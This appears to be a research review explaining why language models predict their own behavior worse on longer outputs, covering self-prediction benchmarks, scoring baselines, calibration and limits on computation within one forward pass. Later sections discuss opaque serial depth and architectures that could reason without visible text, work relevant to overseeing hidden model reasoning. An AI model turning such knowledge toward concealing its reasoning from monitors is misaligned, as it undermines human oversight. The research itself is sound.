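# Why language models predict their own behavior less well as it grows longer

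## What self-prediction is and how its accuracy is measured

In research on large language models, self-prediction is a model's statement about what it would do on a given input. Its accuracy is measured by comparing that statement with what the model does when it receives the input. For example, a developer might ask a model whether it would refuse a certain request, how long its answer would be, or whether it could finish a programming job, and then run the model to find out. Self-prediction would be most useful where running the model first is expensive or risky, as with agents that take many actions on real computer systems, but it also seems least accurate there. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own short answers with some success, but for features of stories and film reviews the approach did no better than always making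 the same guess.

### How a model writes and acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely next token, and once it is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most likely next token. Each step takes one forward pass, which is a single run through the network's fixed stack of layers. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 passes, and the input to every pass after the first includes the tokens the model has already produced.

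The software still has to pick a token from the probabilities. It usually samples, which means it picks at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so later steps can use the written results of earlier ones.

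A model becomes an agent when software executes commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results to it as new input. The full sequence of actions and responses in one run is a trajectory. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), agents had a budget of 70 of these commands, or tool calls, for each software task. Predicting its own trajectory is an extra difficulty for an agent because some of the text that will influence its later actions comes from the environment.

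### The self-prediction test

Binder and colleagues test whether a model can predict a property of its own answer to a request. For example, the request might be to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the", and the property might be the second character of whatever the model writes. In one conversation, the model receives only the request and continues with "Kingdom of Nejd". This is its object-level behavior. In a separate conversation that includes nothing from the first, the researcher asks the model what the second character of its output would be if someone asked it to complete this sentence. The correct prediction is "i". Accuracy is the share of correct predictions over many inputs.

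In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues ask the model to predict a property of its answer, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer the question. They also allow no chain of thought in the prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same rule and explains that a model with room to write could produce the answer first and read the property off it. The untrained models in *Looking Inward* declined about half of the hypothetical questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong prediction, so a low score there partly reflects the model's unwillingness to answer.

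The target of a self-prediction can be a probability distribution rather than a single answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect self-prediction of the second character would put 70% on "a". The target can also be a rate over many inputs. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback, with a separate rate for each exam subject. They suspect that predicting such a rate takes a different kind of knowledge, because a model computes its answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, but a rate over hundreds of prompts does not appear in any single forward pass.

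A correct prediction is not enough to determine how the model arrived at it. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) list internal access, cues in the prompt and general knowledge of how language models behave as possible sources, but they don't try to separate these in their scoring.

### Three kinds of length

"Longer" can mean several things when applied to behavior, and the differences matter for explaining why prediction gets worse.

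Output length is the number of tokens in the behavior. A film review is longer than a one-word answer.

Compositional depth is the number of steps a model must compute in sequence, each using the result of the last. In one puzzle from Zeng and colleagues, a girl places 4 jigsaw pieces a minute, her mother places half as many, and the model must work out how many hours they need to place 360 pieces together. Solving it means halving 4, adding the two rates, dividing 360 by 6, and converting 60 minutes to hours. The puzzle therefore has a compositional depth of four, although its answer, "1", is only one token long.

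Planning horizon is how far ahead of the current token a model's internal states carry information about its output. Suppose a model is about to write a ten-word sentence. If a probe, a small predictor trained to extract facts from internal states, can recover the tenth word before the model writes the first, the horizon in that case spans the whole sentence. Unlike the other two, planning horizon is a property of the model's computation, so nobody can determine it from the finished text. Naphade and colleagues use a behavioral counterpart in which they ask a model for the K-th word it will write, with K between 1 and 10, and forbid any writing before the reply.

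These quantities can vary independently. A request to write "yes" 300 times produces a long output with almost no depth, and a model could represent the last word from the start. The jigsaw puzzle has a short output but much more depth. If the model solves it with a chain of thought, the output grows to perhaps a hundred tokens and the arithmetic stays as deep, but each token needs less of it. In a long story, the hero's name may appear in the first line, when nothing in the model has settled the ending yet.

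The literature does not always distinguish the length of a model's output from how far ahead its internal states reach. Naphade and colleagues use "long-term" introspection to describe a model predicting which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The choice is one letter, and the behavior is long only because of the reasoning before it. "Long-term" therefore refers to output length here, and the task does not directly measure how far ahead any internal state reaches.

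### Four questions that look alike

If a model has to write a Python function that returns the largest element of a list, one could ask it at least four questions about its own code.

A model could try to predict the text of a function it would write. Zeng and colleagues include a task of this kind and score the prediction by its similarity to the real output.

In a recognition task, a model inspects a finished text, such as a function, and judges whether it wrote it. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten models texts written by all ten and asked each model whether it was the author. A model can appear to recognize its own writing when it is only judging quality, so *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also examines subsets of the data where quality should be less useful as a clue. Neither success nor failure at recognition shows whether a model could have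 predicted the text before writing it.

A model could predict a coarse property, such as whether its code will contain a loop, without knowing the exact text if it has a good sense of the usual approach. But predicting from the usual approach can give the wrong answer. On another coding problem, Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It gave 92%, reasoning that most solutions would use "max", but only one of its five sampled solutions called a function on the list.

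Finally, a model could predict whether its code will pass the tests. Binder and colleagues treat this as a variant of self-prediction in which the answer depends on what is true about the problem, which the model cannot check directly. A model might predict its code word for word and still be wrong about whether it works, or correctly judge that the task is easy without knowing what it would write. Barkan and colleagues also distinguish forecasts made before an attempt from judgments made afterwards, which are not strictly predictions because the model can inspect its own work.

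### Baselines and skill

The main reason to distrust raw accuracy is that a model can score well without any self-knowledge. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a researcher makes a small edit to each of 100 prompts and asks a model whether the edit would change its answer. The answer changes in 5 cases, so a model that always says "no change" is right 95 times.

Researchers usually correct for this by comparing accuracy with the most-common-answer baseline, the score from always guessing the most frequent behavior. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, Binder and colleagues count a self-prediction accuracy of 80% or less as a failure. Zeng and colleagues subtract the baseline from the score and call the difference skill, so the model that always says "no change" has a skill of zero.

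Suppose the same model instead flags five of the 100 prompts and is right about three. It has two false alarms and two misses, so its accuracy is 96% and its skill is 0.01. A second model changes its answer on half of the prompts and predicts 70 of the 100 outcomes correctly. Its accuracy is 26 points lower, but its skill is 0.20. Skill ranks the two models more sensibly than accuracy does, but the maximum possible skill depends on the baseline. The first model's baseline is 95%, so its skill could be at most 0.05, while the second's baseline is 50%, so its skill could reach 0.50. The first model achieved a fifth of its maximum skill, and the second achieved two fifths.

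The choice of baseline also varies with the type of question. Zeng and colleagues use the average behavior as the baseline for numerical answers. For free text they set it at zero, so any overlap with the real output, even a stock opening phrase, counts as skill. A skill of 0.2 on full-text prediction is therefore not comparable to the same score on a yes-or-no question.

### Calibration and discrimination

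Predictions given as probabilities can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank successes above failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

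An example shows how AUROC and overconfidence differ. A model forecasts its chance of success on each of four tasks, then attempts them. It forecasts 90% and 80% for the two tasks it completes, and 85% and 70% for the two it fails. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. The average forecast is about 81% and the true success rate is 50%, so the model is overconfident by about 31 points. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast would reduce the overconfidence to about 1 point but leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the ranking would not change.

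A model can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. If it gives every task a 50% chance of success and completes half of them, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its forecasts don't show which tasks it is more likely to complete. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, so an improvement in it could come from either. Discrimination is probably more important for someone deciding which jobs to give an agent, because an outsider with a record of past results can correct uniform overconfidence but cannot supply a missing ranking of tasks.

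Blandfort and Pawar apply the same division to rates. They use correlation to check whether a model's stated rates are higher in the situations where it misbehaves more, and signed bias to check whether those rates are too low overall. When asked how often it would give in to pushback, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every exam subject, so its answers didn't rank the subjects.

### The noise ceiling

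Even a perfect predictor would score below 100% on most of these tests. In the animal example, the best single guess for the second character is "a", which would be right only 70% of the time. Estimating rates from few runs causes a similar problem. If a model uses a loop in 30% of its solutions, five runs can give an estimate of 20% or 40% but never 30%, so a correct forecast would always look wrong. The typical error of such an estimate is about 20 points.

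The noise ceiling is the best score that a perfect predictor could reach given this randomness. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulation for each combination of model and evaluation, report correlations as a fraction of it, and drop combinations where the behavior is too noisy or too constant to rank. Without the ceiling, a low correlation could result from poor self-prediction or from behavior that even a perfect predictor could not predict well.

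Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together changes the order of its arithmetic, which changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models to produce different chains of thought. The ceiling therefore probably drops as outputs get longer, even at temperature 0.

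### Why comparisons across lengths mislead

Short and long behaviors usually differ in more than length, so a gap in self-prediction accuracy between them may not be caused by length alone.

One difference between the short-answer and long-answer tests in *Looking Inward* is the property being predicted. The short-answer tests include the second character of a reply and whether a number is even, and the long-answer tests include the name of a story's main character and the number of words in a response. A word count has hundreds of possible values, compared with two for an even-or-odd question, so predicting it exactly would be hard even for a predictor with an excellent general idea of the text.

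Task difficulty can also change the measured accuracy of self-prediction without any change in self-knowledge. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of success on every task. If it succeeds on 75% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points on the short tasks and 40 on the long ones, although its forecasts reflect no self-knowledge in either case. Difficulty can also affect AUROC, because tasks are easier to rank when some are trivial and others impossible than when all are about equally hard.

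Answer length can also bias the scoring. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined confidence scores based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 99%, a 10-token answer gets about 90% and a 200-token answer about 13%, regardless of quality. If the grading method also marks down long answers, as some measures of word overlap do, the confidence score will seem to detect errors when it and the grade both just reflect length. In the paper's experiments, token count alone was competitive with methods designed to measure uncertainty when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when another language model graded them.

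In the recognition results of Bai and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 82.1% on texts of about 100 words to 72.3% on texts of about 500. At least part of this drop is a change in how readily models claim authorship, so it would be a mistake to read it as recognition fading with length. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%, and no model beat that at either length. The lowest score on the longer texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by always answering "yes".

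Agentic evaluations also differ in what the model can see before it predicts its behavior. In Blandfort and Pawar's single-turn evaluations, it could see everything that defined the situation, but in their agentic ones it saw only the opening state. The model may then predict poorly because it doesn't know how the interaction will unfold, a problem that even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't solve.

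A fair comparison would keep the property and the kind of prompt fixed, vary one kind of length, and report the baseline and the noise ceiling at each length. The K-th word task comes fairly close, since the question stays the same and only the word's position changes. But the first word of a reply is often formulaic and the tenth seldom is, so later words are probably harder to guess. Accuracy at the tenth word therefore needs its own baseline.

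## Self-prediction of short and long answers

Some of the evidence that models predict short answers better than long ones comes from a training experiment by Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models, GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 30,000 examples each. Each example paired a hypothetical question about the model's own answer with the correct reply, which they got by running the model. The examples contained no chain of thought, so the models learned to reply immediately.

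### Training on short answers

The training requests came from six datasets and required a model to continue a sentence from Wikipedia, name the next country or color in a list, answer a science question, or choose between two options in a dilemma about money or power. The test used six other datasets, including lists of animals, sentences from stories and exam questions. Training and testing covered the same properties: one of the first three characters or words of the answer, whether it began with a vowel, whether a number was even, whether the chosen option belonged to a given set, and whether it matched a described attitude such as wealth-seeking. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new requests, but not to new properties.

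Before training, GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new datasets was 32.6%, only slightly higher than if it had always given the most common answer. Training raised it to 49.4%. Llama reached 48.5% and GPT-4 49.6%, while GPT-3.5 did noticeably worse. Part of the gain probably came from the models refusing less often, since refusals counted as errors. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Llama predicted GPT-4o less well than GPT-4o predicted itself, even though Llama was trained on the same examples of GPT-4o's behavior and presumably answered as readily.

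The trained models also gave reasonable probabilities, although the training examples contained only their most likely answer to each request. Binder and colleagues ran Llama 20 times on each of many animal lists and compared how often each character came second in its answer with how often the model predicted it would. The average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after.

Training in self-prediction generalized little to other tasks. The Situational Awareness Dataset is a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. GPT-4o's score on one of its tasks, predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training, rose from 26% to 41%, but its score on the whole benchmark rose only from 47% to 48%.

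### Where self-prediction failed

In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues tried six harder properties, and most models failed to beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The appendix gives an example of each property but no accuracy figures, so how far the models fell short is unknown.

| Property | Request in the example | What the model had to predict | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
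| Main character | Write a detective story | The character's full name | About 500 words |
| Length | Explain photosynthesis in a short paragraph | 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20 | A paragraph |
| Sentiment | Review a film, with strong approval or disapproval | Positive or negative | Under 100 words |
| Influence of an opinion | Answer a multiple-choice question after hearing that a professor favors B | Whether the answer would differ without the professor's opinion | A choice of letter |
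| Response to doubt | Answer a multiple-choice question, then face "Are you sure?" | Whether the answer would change | A choice of letter |
| Correctness | Answer a multiple-choice question | Whether the answer would be correct | A choice of letter |

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and then determining its property, and that a long answer has too many tokens to compute in one forward pass. This could explain the failures on the story, the explanation and the review. But models also failed on the three multiple-choice properties, where the behavior is a choice among a few letters, so output length cannot be the only thing that makes a property hard to predict. A property that models failed to predict in these early experiments may still be predictable. When the researchers later trained Llama specifically to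 predict its response to "Are you sure?", it reached 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%.

Some of the failures on long answers seem to have causes other than the difficulty of predicting far ahead. The question about length asked only which of three ranges the word count would fall in, and almost any paragraph about photosynthesis has more than 20 words, so the baseline was probably too high for even a perfect predictor to beat by much. The review had to express strong approval or disapproval, so its first few words would probably reveal the verdict, and a detective story often names the detective in its first sentence. A model might therefore need to predict only a dozen words to get either one right. Both may be hard to predict because the choice is so arbitrary. Little in the request favors one surname over another, for example.

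GPT-4o's failure to predict the third word of its answer is probably the most informative. It did not beat the baseline even after training on exactly this question, although the output is short and the baseline is presumably low because third words vary so much. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, struggled even with the second character. Words are harder to guess than characters at any position, so these results don't isolate the effect of distance. They do suggest that self-prediction starts to fail within a few words, long before an answer reaches the length of a story.

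### Predicting a word by its position

Naphade and colleagues tested the same ability without self-prediction training. They gave models 200 open-ended creative-writing requests and asked for the K-th word of the reply, counting only exact matches as correct. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 55.8%. Larger models did not reliably score higher. For example, Hermes is the larger of the two Llama-based models, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 58.6%.

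These scores look better than the third-word result in *Looking Inward*, but it is unclear how far ahead the models were predicting. Naphade and colleagues put K between 1 and 10 in the main text, but write in the appendix that they evaluated only the first, second and third words. They also report one score per model, pooled over all positions, so the scores don't show whether accuracy declines with distance. A model that was right about 95% of first words, 55% of second words and 30% of third words would average 60%, the same as a model that was right 60% of the time at every position.

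The results also lack a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so formulaic openings may account for part of the scores. The prompt may also raise the scores, because the sample reply it includes to show the required format contains the word "The". A model that copied the sample would be right whenever its answer began with "The".

In a separate experiment, Naphade and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict its first words without looking ahead. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 requests, teaching it to begin its replies with words assigned at random from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question absent from the training. With its output restricted to the 50 words, the model predicted the assigned words more often than it had before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to associate each request with a word,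 and used that association both to reply and to answer questions about the reply. Such associations might explain some of the success models have in predicting their opening words, but they would probably help little with the hundredth word of a new story, which depends on the 99 words before it.

The same benchmark contains a more favorable result for predicting long behavior. On 196 ethical dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues compared a model's choices after written reasoning with its immediate answers and its predictions of those choices. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But the predictions covered only the final choice, and the model could have narrowed the gap just by giving less extreme probabilities, because the comparison used KL divergence, which heavily penalizes confident errors. If the model chooses the first action 70%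 of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 60% scores far better than an immediate answer of 95%, even if the caution reflects no self-knowledge.

### Predicting features and full outputs

Zeng and colleagues built a broader benchmark to test 18 models that had received no special training in self-prediction. Its nine main tasks use school mathematics problems, Python functions, potentially harmful requests, and questions that test for social stereotypes. In some tasks, the model predicts how an edit to the prompt would affect its answer. In others, it predicts its whole output, or the probability that the output will have a certain feature. The researchers averaged the results of five runs, each using 25 examples from each of the four sources.

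Unlike the experiments of Binder and colleagues, this benchmark lets models reason before they predict. The default limit is 4,096 tokens for models that support one, so a model could draft a short answer in full and inspect it before predicting. Reasoning raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others.

A model can mispredict its answer even when that answer is a single number. In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one less than the problem implies. This changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models had predicted that the note would make no difference. When GPT-5.5 solved the problem, it calculated the correct weight, noticed the conflict, and eventually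 decided that the note took precedence. When it predicted its answer, it reasoned that it would stick to the calculation. The prediction did not reproduce the long deliberation that led to the answer.

The feature task is closest to the properties in *Looking Inward*. A model might have to estimate the probability that its solution to a mathematics problem will exceed 200 words, that its code will contain a loop, or that its reply to a risky request will include a safety warning. The score for each estimate is one minus the squared error. An estimate of 80% for a feature that appears in every sampled answer therefore scores 0.96.

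Across six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average score on this task was 0.767. A model that always answered 50% would score at least 0.75, because its error could not exceed 0.5 and its squared error could not exceed 0.25. The benchmark's own baseline, which always guesses the model's average rate, must do at least as well. The six models' average skill, meaning their margin over that baseline, was therefore at most about 0.017. A plain-text answer format gave almost the same score, 0.768, so badly formatted answers probably aren't the reason. This result is weak, given that the models were predicting coarse features of ordinary outputs and had room to reason.

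In the full-output task, the amount of text the model must predict depends on the subject. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it predicts only its final answer, while for programming and safety requests it predicts the code or the reply. One version of the question also shows the model its answer to the original prompt and asks what it would write if the prompt were edited. The model can do well on this version by repeating its old answer when the edit changes little.

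The zero baseline for this task inflates the benchmark's overall results. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that such averages depend heavily on full-output prediction and another task with a zero baseline, in which the model proposes an edit that would change its answer. If DeepSeek's skill were 0.5 on each of these two tasks, it would average less than 0.05 on the other seven.

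### Why recognition can improve with length

In an older experiment, GPT-4 predicted its own output better when the text was longer. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) asked models to pick, from five options, the next few words they would write to continue a passage. One option was the model's own continuation, three came from other models, and one was the original text. For example, one passage about a quilt ended with the word "Other", and the options included "famous quilts include", "figures represented on" and "notable figures whose". The researchers varied the length of the options from one word to six, using passages from Wikipedia and opening lines from everyday conversations.

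The three smaller GPT-3 models did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, at every length. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on dialogue, with no clear gain from longer options. GPT-4 improved with length and reached 59.9% on dialogue with six-word options, but it scored only 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues phrase the question as a prediction, but it tests recognition because the options are already in the prompt. The model only has to judge which option is most like its own writing, without generating the continuation internally, and every additional word is another clue.

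Such clues can add up quickly. Suppose each word of the true continuation is twice as likely to come from GPT-4 as from any of the four alternatives, and treat the words as independent. After one word, the odds for the correct option against each alternative are 2 to 1, so a perfect judge would give it a probability of 2/6, or 33%. After six words, the odds against each alternative are 64 to 1, and the probability is 64/68, or 94%.

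Predicting exact text gets harder with length because each extra word is another chance to be wrong. If a model could predict each word of its answer with 80% accuracy given the words before it, it would get a one-word answer right 80% of the time and a six-word answer entirely right only 26% of the time. Predicting a single property of the text doesn't have to get harder with length. If the first sentence of a story names the hero, the name is just as easy to predict when 400 more words follow. The difficulty grows when the property depends on more of the text, or on text further from the start.

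GPT-4's success on dialogue may also involve less self-knowledge than it seems to. The competing models were much weaker, so picking the most fluent option would often have been enough. The prompt also included one to ten solved examples, which could have shown GPT-4 what its own continuations looked like. GPT-4 may have done so much better on dialogue than on Wikipedia partly because its dialogue was more distinctive. Measured by how many characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other, its continuations differed from the alternatives by 78% to 81% on dialogue and by 69% to 74% on Wikipedia.

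Scores also depend on the test format. In Bai and colleagues' recognition test, where accuracy fell on longer texts, models judged one text at a time and could answer "no" every time. In a five-way choice, the model must pick one option, so a general reluctance to claim authorship cannot lower its score.

### How well the experiments isolate length

Chen and colleagues come closest to varying length alone, but they measure recognition rather than prediction. Their comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because they kept only passages for which all five options were different. Five models or authors are much less likely to all differ in their first word than in their first six words, so the one-word questions probably came from a smaller and more unusual set of passages.

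The prediction experiments give good evidence that self-prediction is poor for many properties of long answers, but much weaker evidence that length itself is the cause. Binder and colleagues changed the property and the request along with the length of the answer. The K-th word task keeps the question fixed, but its scores are pooled, which obscures any trend. Zeng and colleagues use the same kinds of question for long and short outputs, but the long and short outputs cover different subjects, so comparing them would not separate the effect of length from that of subject matter.

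A more direct test could ask a model to predict the detective's name in 50-, 200- and 1,000-word versions of the detective story. At each length, one prompt would tell the model to name the detective in the first sentence, and another would tell it to withhold the name until the last. If total length makes prediction hard, accuracy should fall with length under both prompts. If the distance to the relevant words matters instead, accuracy should fall only when the name comes last. The name might also be equally easy to predict under both prompts, which would suggest that the model chooses it before it starts writing.

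## How much of its own answer a model can compute before writing it

Binder and colleagues propose that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. In their example, a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The model would first compute "Fuji", as if it had been asked only to continue the phrase, and then work out that the second character is "u". Both steps would have to fit into the forward pass that produces the reply, with "Fuji" forming in a middle layer and "u" in a later one.

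If this is right, predicting an answer takes more layers than giving it. Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs 50 to settle on "Fuji", which leaves 30 to find the second letter. If it had to compute a three-word answer one word at a time, at 50 layers each, it would need 150 layers to reach the third word, more than it has. This would be consistent with GPT-4o's failure to predict its third word even after training.

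### The evidence for self-simulation

Behavioral evidence comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second round of training included no questions about hypothetical behavior, but it changed how GPT-4o answered other requests too. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model relying on a memorized description of its habits would have kept predicting the old answers, while one that predicts using the same weights it uses to reply would update automatically. The update was far from complete, though, since nearly two thirds of the predictions missed the new answer.

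The trained models' probabilities were reasonable even for their second and third most likely answers. Binder and colleagues think this might mean that a model simulates a distribution of possible answers rather than a single one.

The two-step mechanism remains a conjecture. Binder and colleagues did not look inside any model for an early "Fuji" and a later "u", though they suggest doing so in open-weight models such as Llama. A model could also base both its answer and its prediction on a learned association between a request and a word, like those Naphade and colleagues trained into Qwen3-8B, without any simulation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models, but argues that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. The order of the steps is uncertain too, because *Layer-Order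 Inversion* (2026) questions whether models carry out successive steps of reasoning in successive layers.

### One pass against 500

A 500-token story takes 500 forward passes, while a one-token prediction about it, made without written reasoning, takes one.

Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers. Each layer can read what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured how much sequential work this allows. They broke a pass into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and looked for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the chain has at most 11,662 operations.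 Each token the model writes lets another chain start where the last one ended, so a 500-token story allows a chain of nearly six million operations.

Most of that chain is irrelevant to a property that the first sentence settles, such as the hero's name. The number of dependent steps between the request and the property is therefore what matters, and it can be much smaller than the length of the text. Many long calculations also need few dependent steps. A network can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. A trail of clues, where each answer determines the next question, usually can't be shortened this way.

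Computer scientists have studied this limit by comparing transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) review the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that writes no intermediate tokens can only solve problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and gates that include majority votes, though the layers can get wider as the input grows.

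A model can get past this limit by writing enough intermediate tokens. If their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays inside TC<sup>0</sup>. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, an idealized transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) concludes that many sequential problems may need written reasoning that grows in proportion to the input.

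These theorems support the explanation only loosely. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't determine how many steps a particular model can fit into a pass. Nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, although most researchers believe it is. Models can also fail at problems that the theorems don't rule out. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering without a chain of thought were close to random at judging whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Circuits in TC<sup>0</sup> can solve this problem, so the failure probably reflects what the models had learned rather than what their architecture permits.

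The theory applies more directly to agents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to plan much in one pass. An agent asked to immediately predict its twentieth action would face this kind of problem.

### Questions with two or more hops

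Experiments on multi-hop questions give a better idea of how many steps a model can complete in practice before it writes its answer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Self-simulation would have the same structure, with the model's own answer in place of Tesla's age.

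Early results were mixed, partly because a model may have seen the two facts together in training and memorized the combined answer. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without written reasoning, but only with a lot of training data. Familiarity with the facts and practice in combining them therefore seem to matter, as well as the number of layers.

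Newer models are much better at this. Greenblatt used natural facts but chose questions that were hard to answer by memory or guessing. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but may have missed some hidden reasoning.

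In a related test, adding one step greatly reduced accuracy. When asked for the sum of two recalled facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum, they were right 7.3% and 36.0% of the time. Models can recall the two facts in parallel, but they need the sum before they can look up the element. Determining the second character of an answer also requires an extra step after finding the answer, so a model could be very good at answering a question immediately and still be poor at predicting a property of its answer.

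The difficulty of each hop matters too. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions more than 75% of the time. It only had to match entries in the tables, not recall facts from training. Producing its own next sentence is presumably harder than matching a table entry, so a model simulating itself may run out of layers sooner than these scores suggest.

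Adding meaningless text after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Greenblatt's earlier *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found a smaller gain for Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the path from the question to the answer, which still passes through each layer once. Tests that forbid written reasoning may therefore underestimate how well a model could predict itself in a single pass.

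### Whether newer architectures change the limit

Models seem to have improved on these questions mainly by using their layers better. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure similar to that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and finds that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

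Some architectures get more depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through 22 blocks of layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 blocks. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of GPT-6 Astra works this way. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth might allow another hop or two, but it would close little of the gap between one pass and 500.

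Models that feed their internal states back into the first layer without turning them into words would be a larger change. Sheffield and colleagues explain that the depth of such a model is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these hidden steps. The model could in principle simulate a whole story before writing any text, so the one-pass limit would no longer apply to its immediate predictions.

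### When a step changes inside a larger problem

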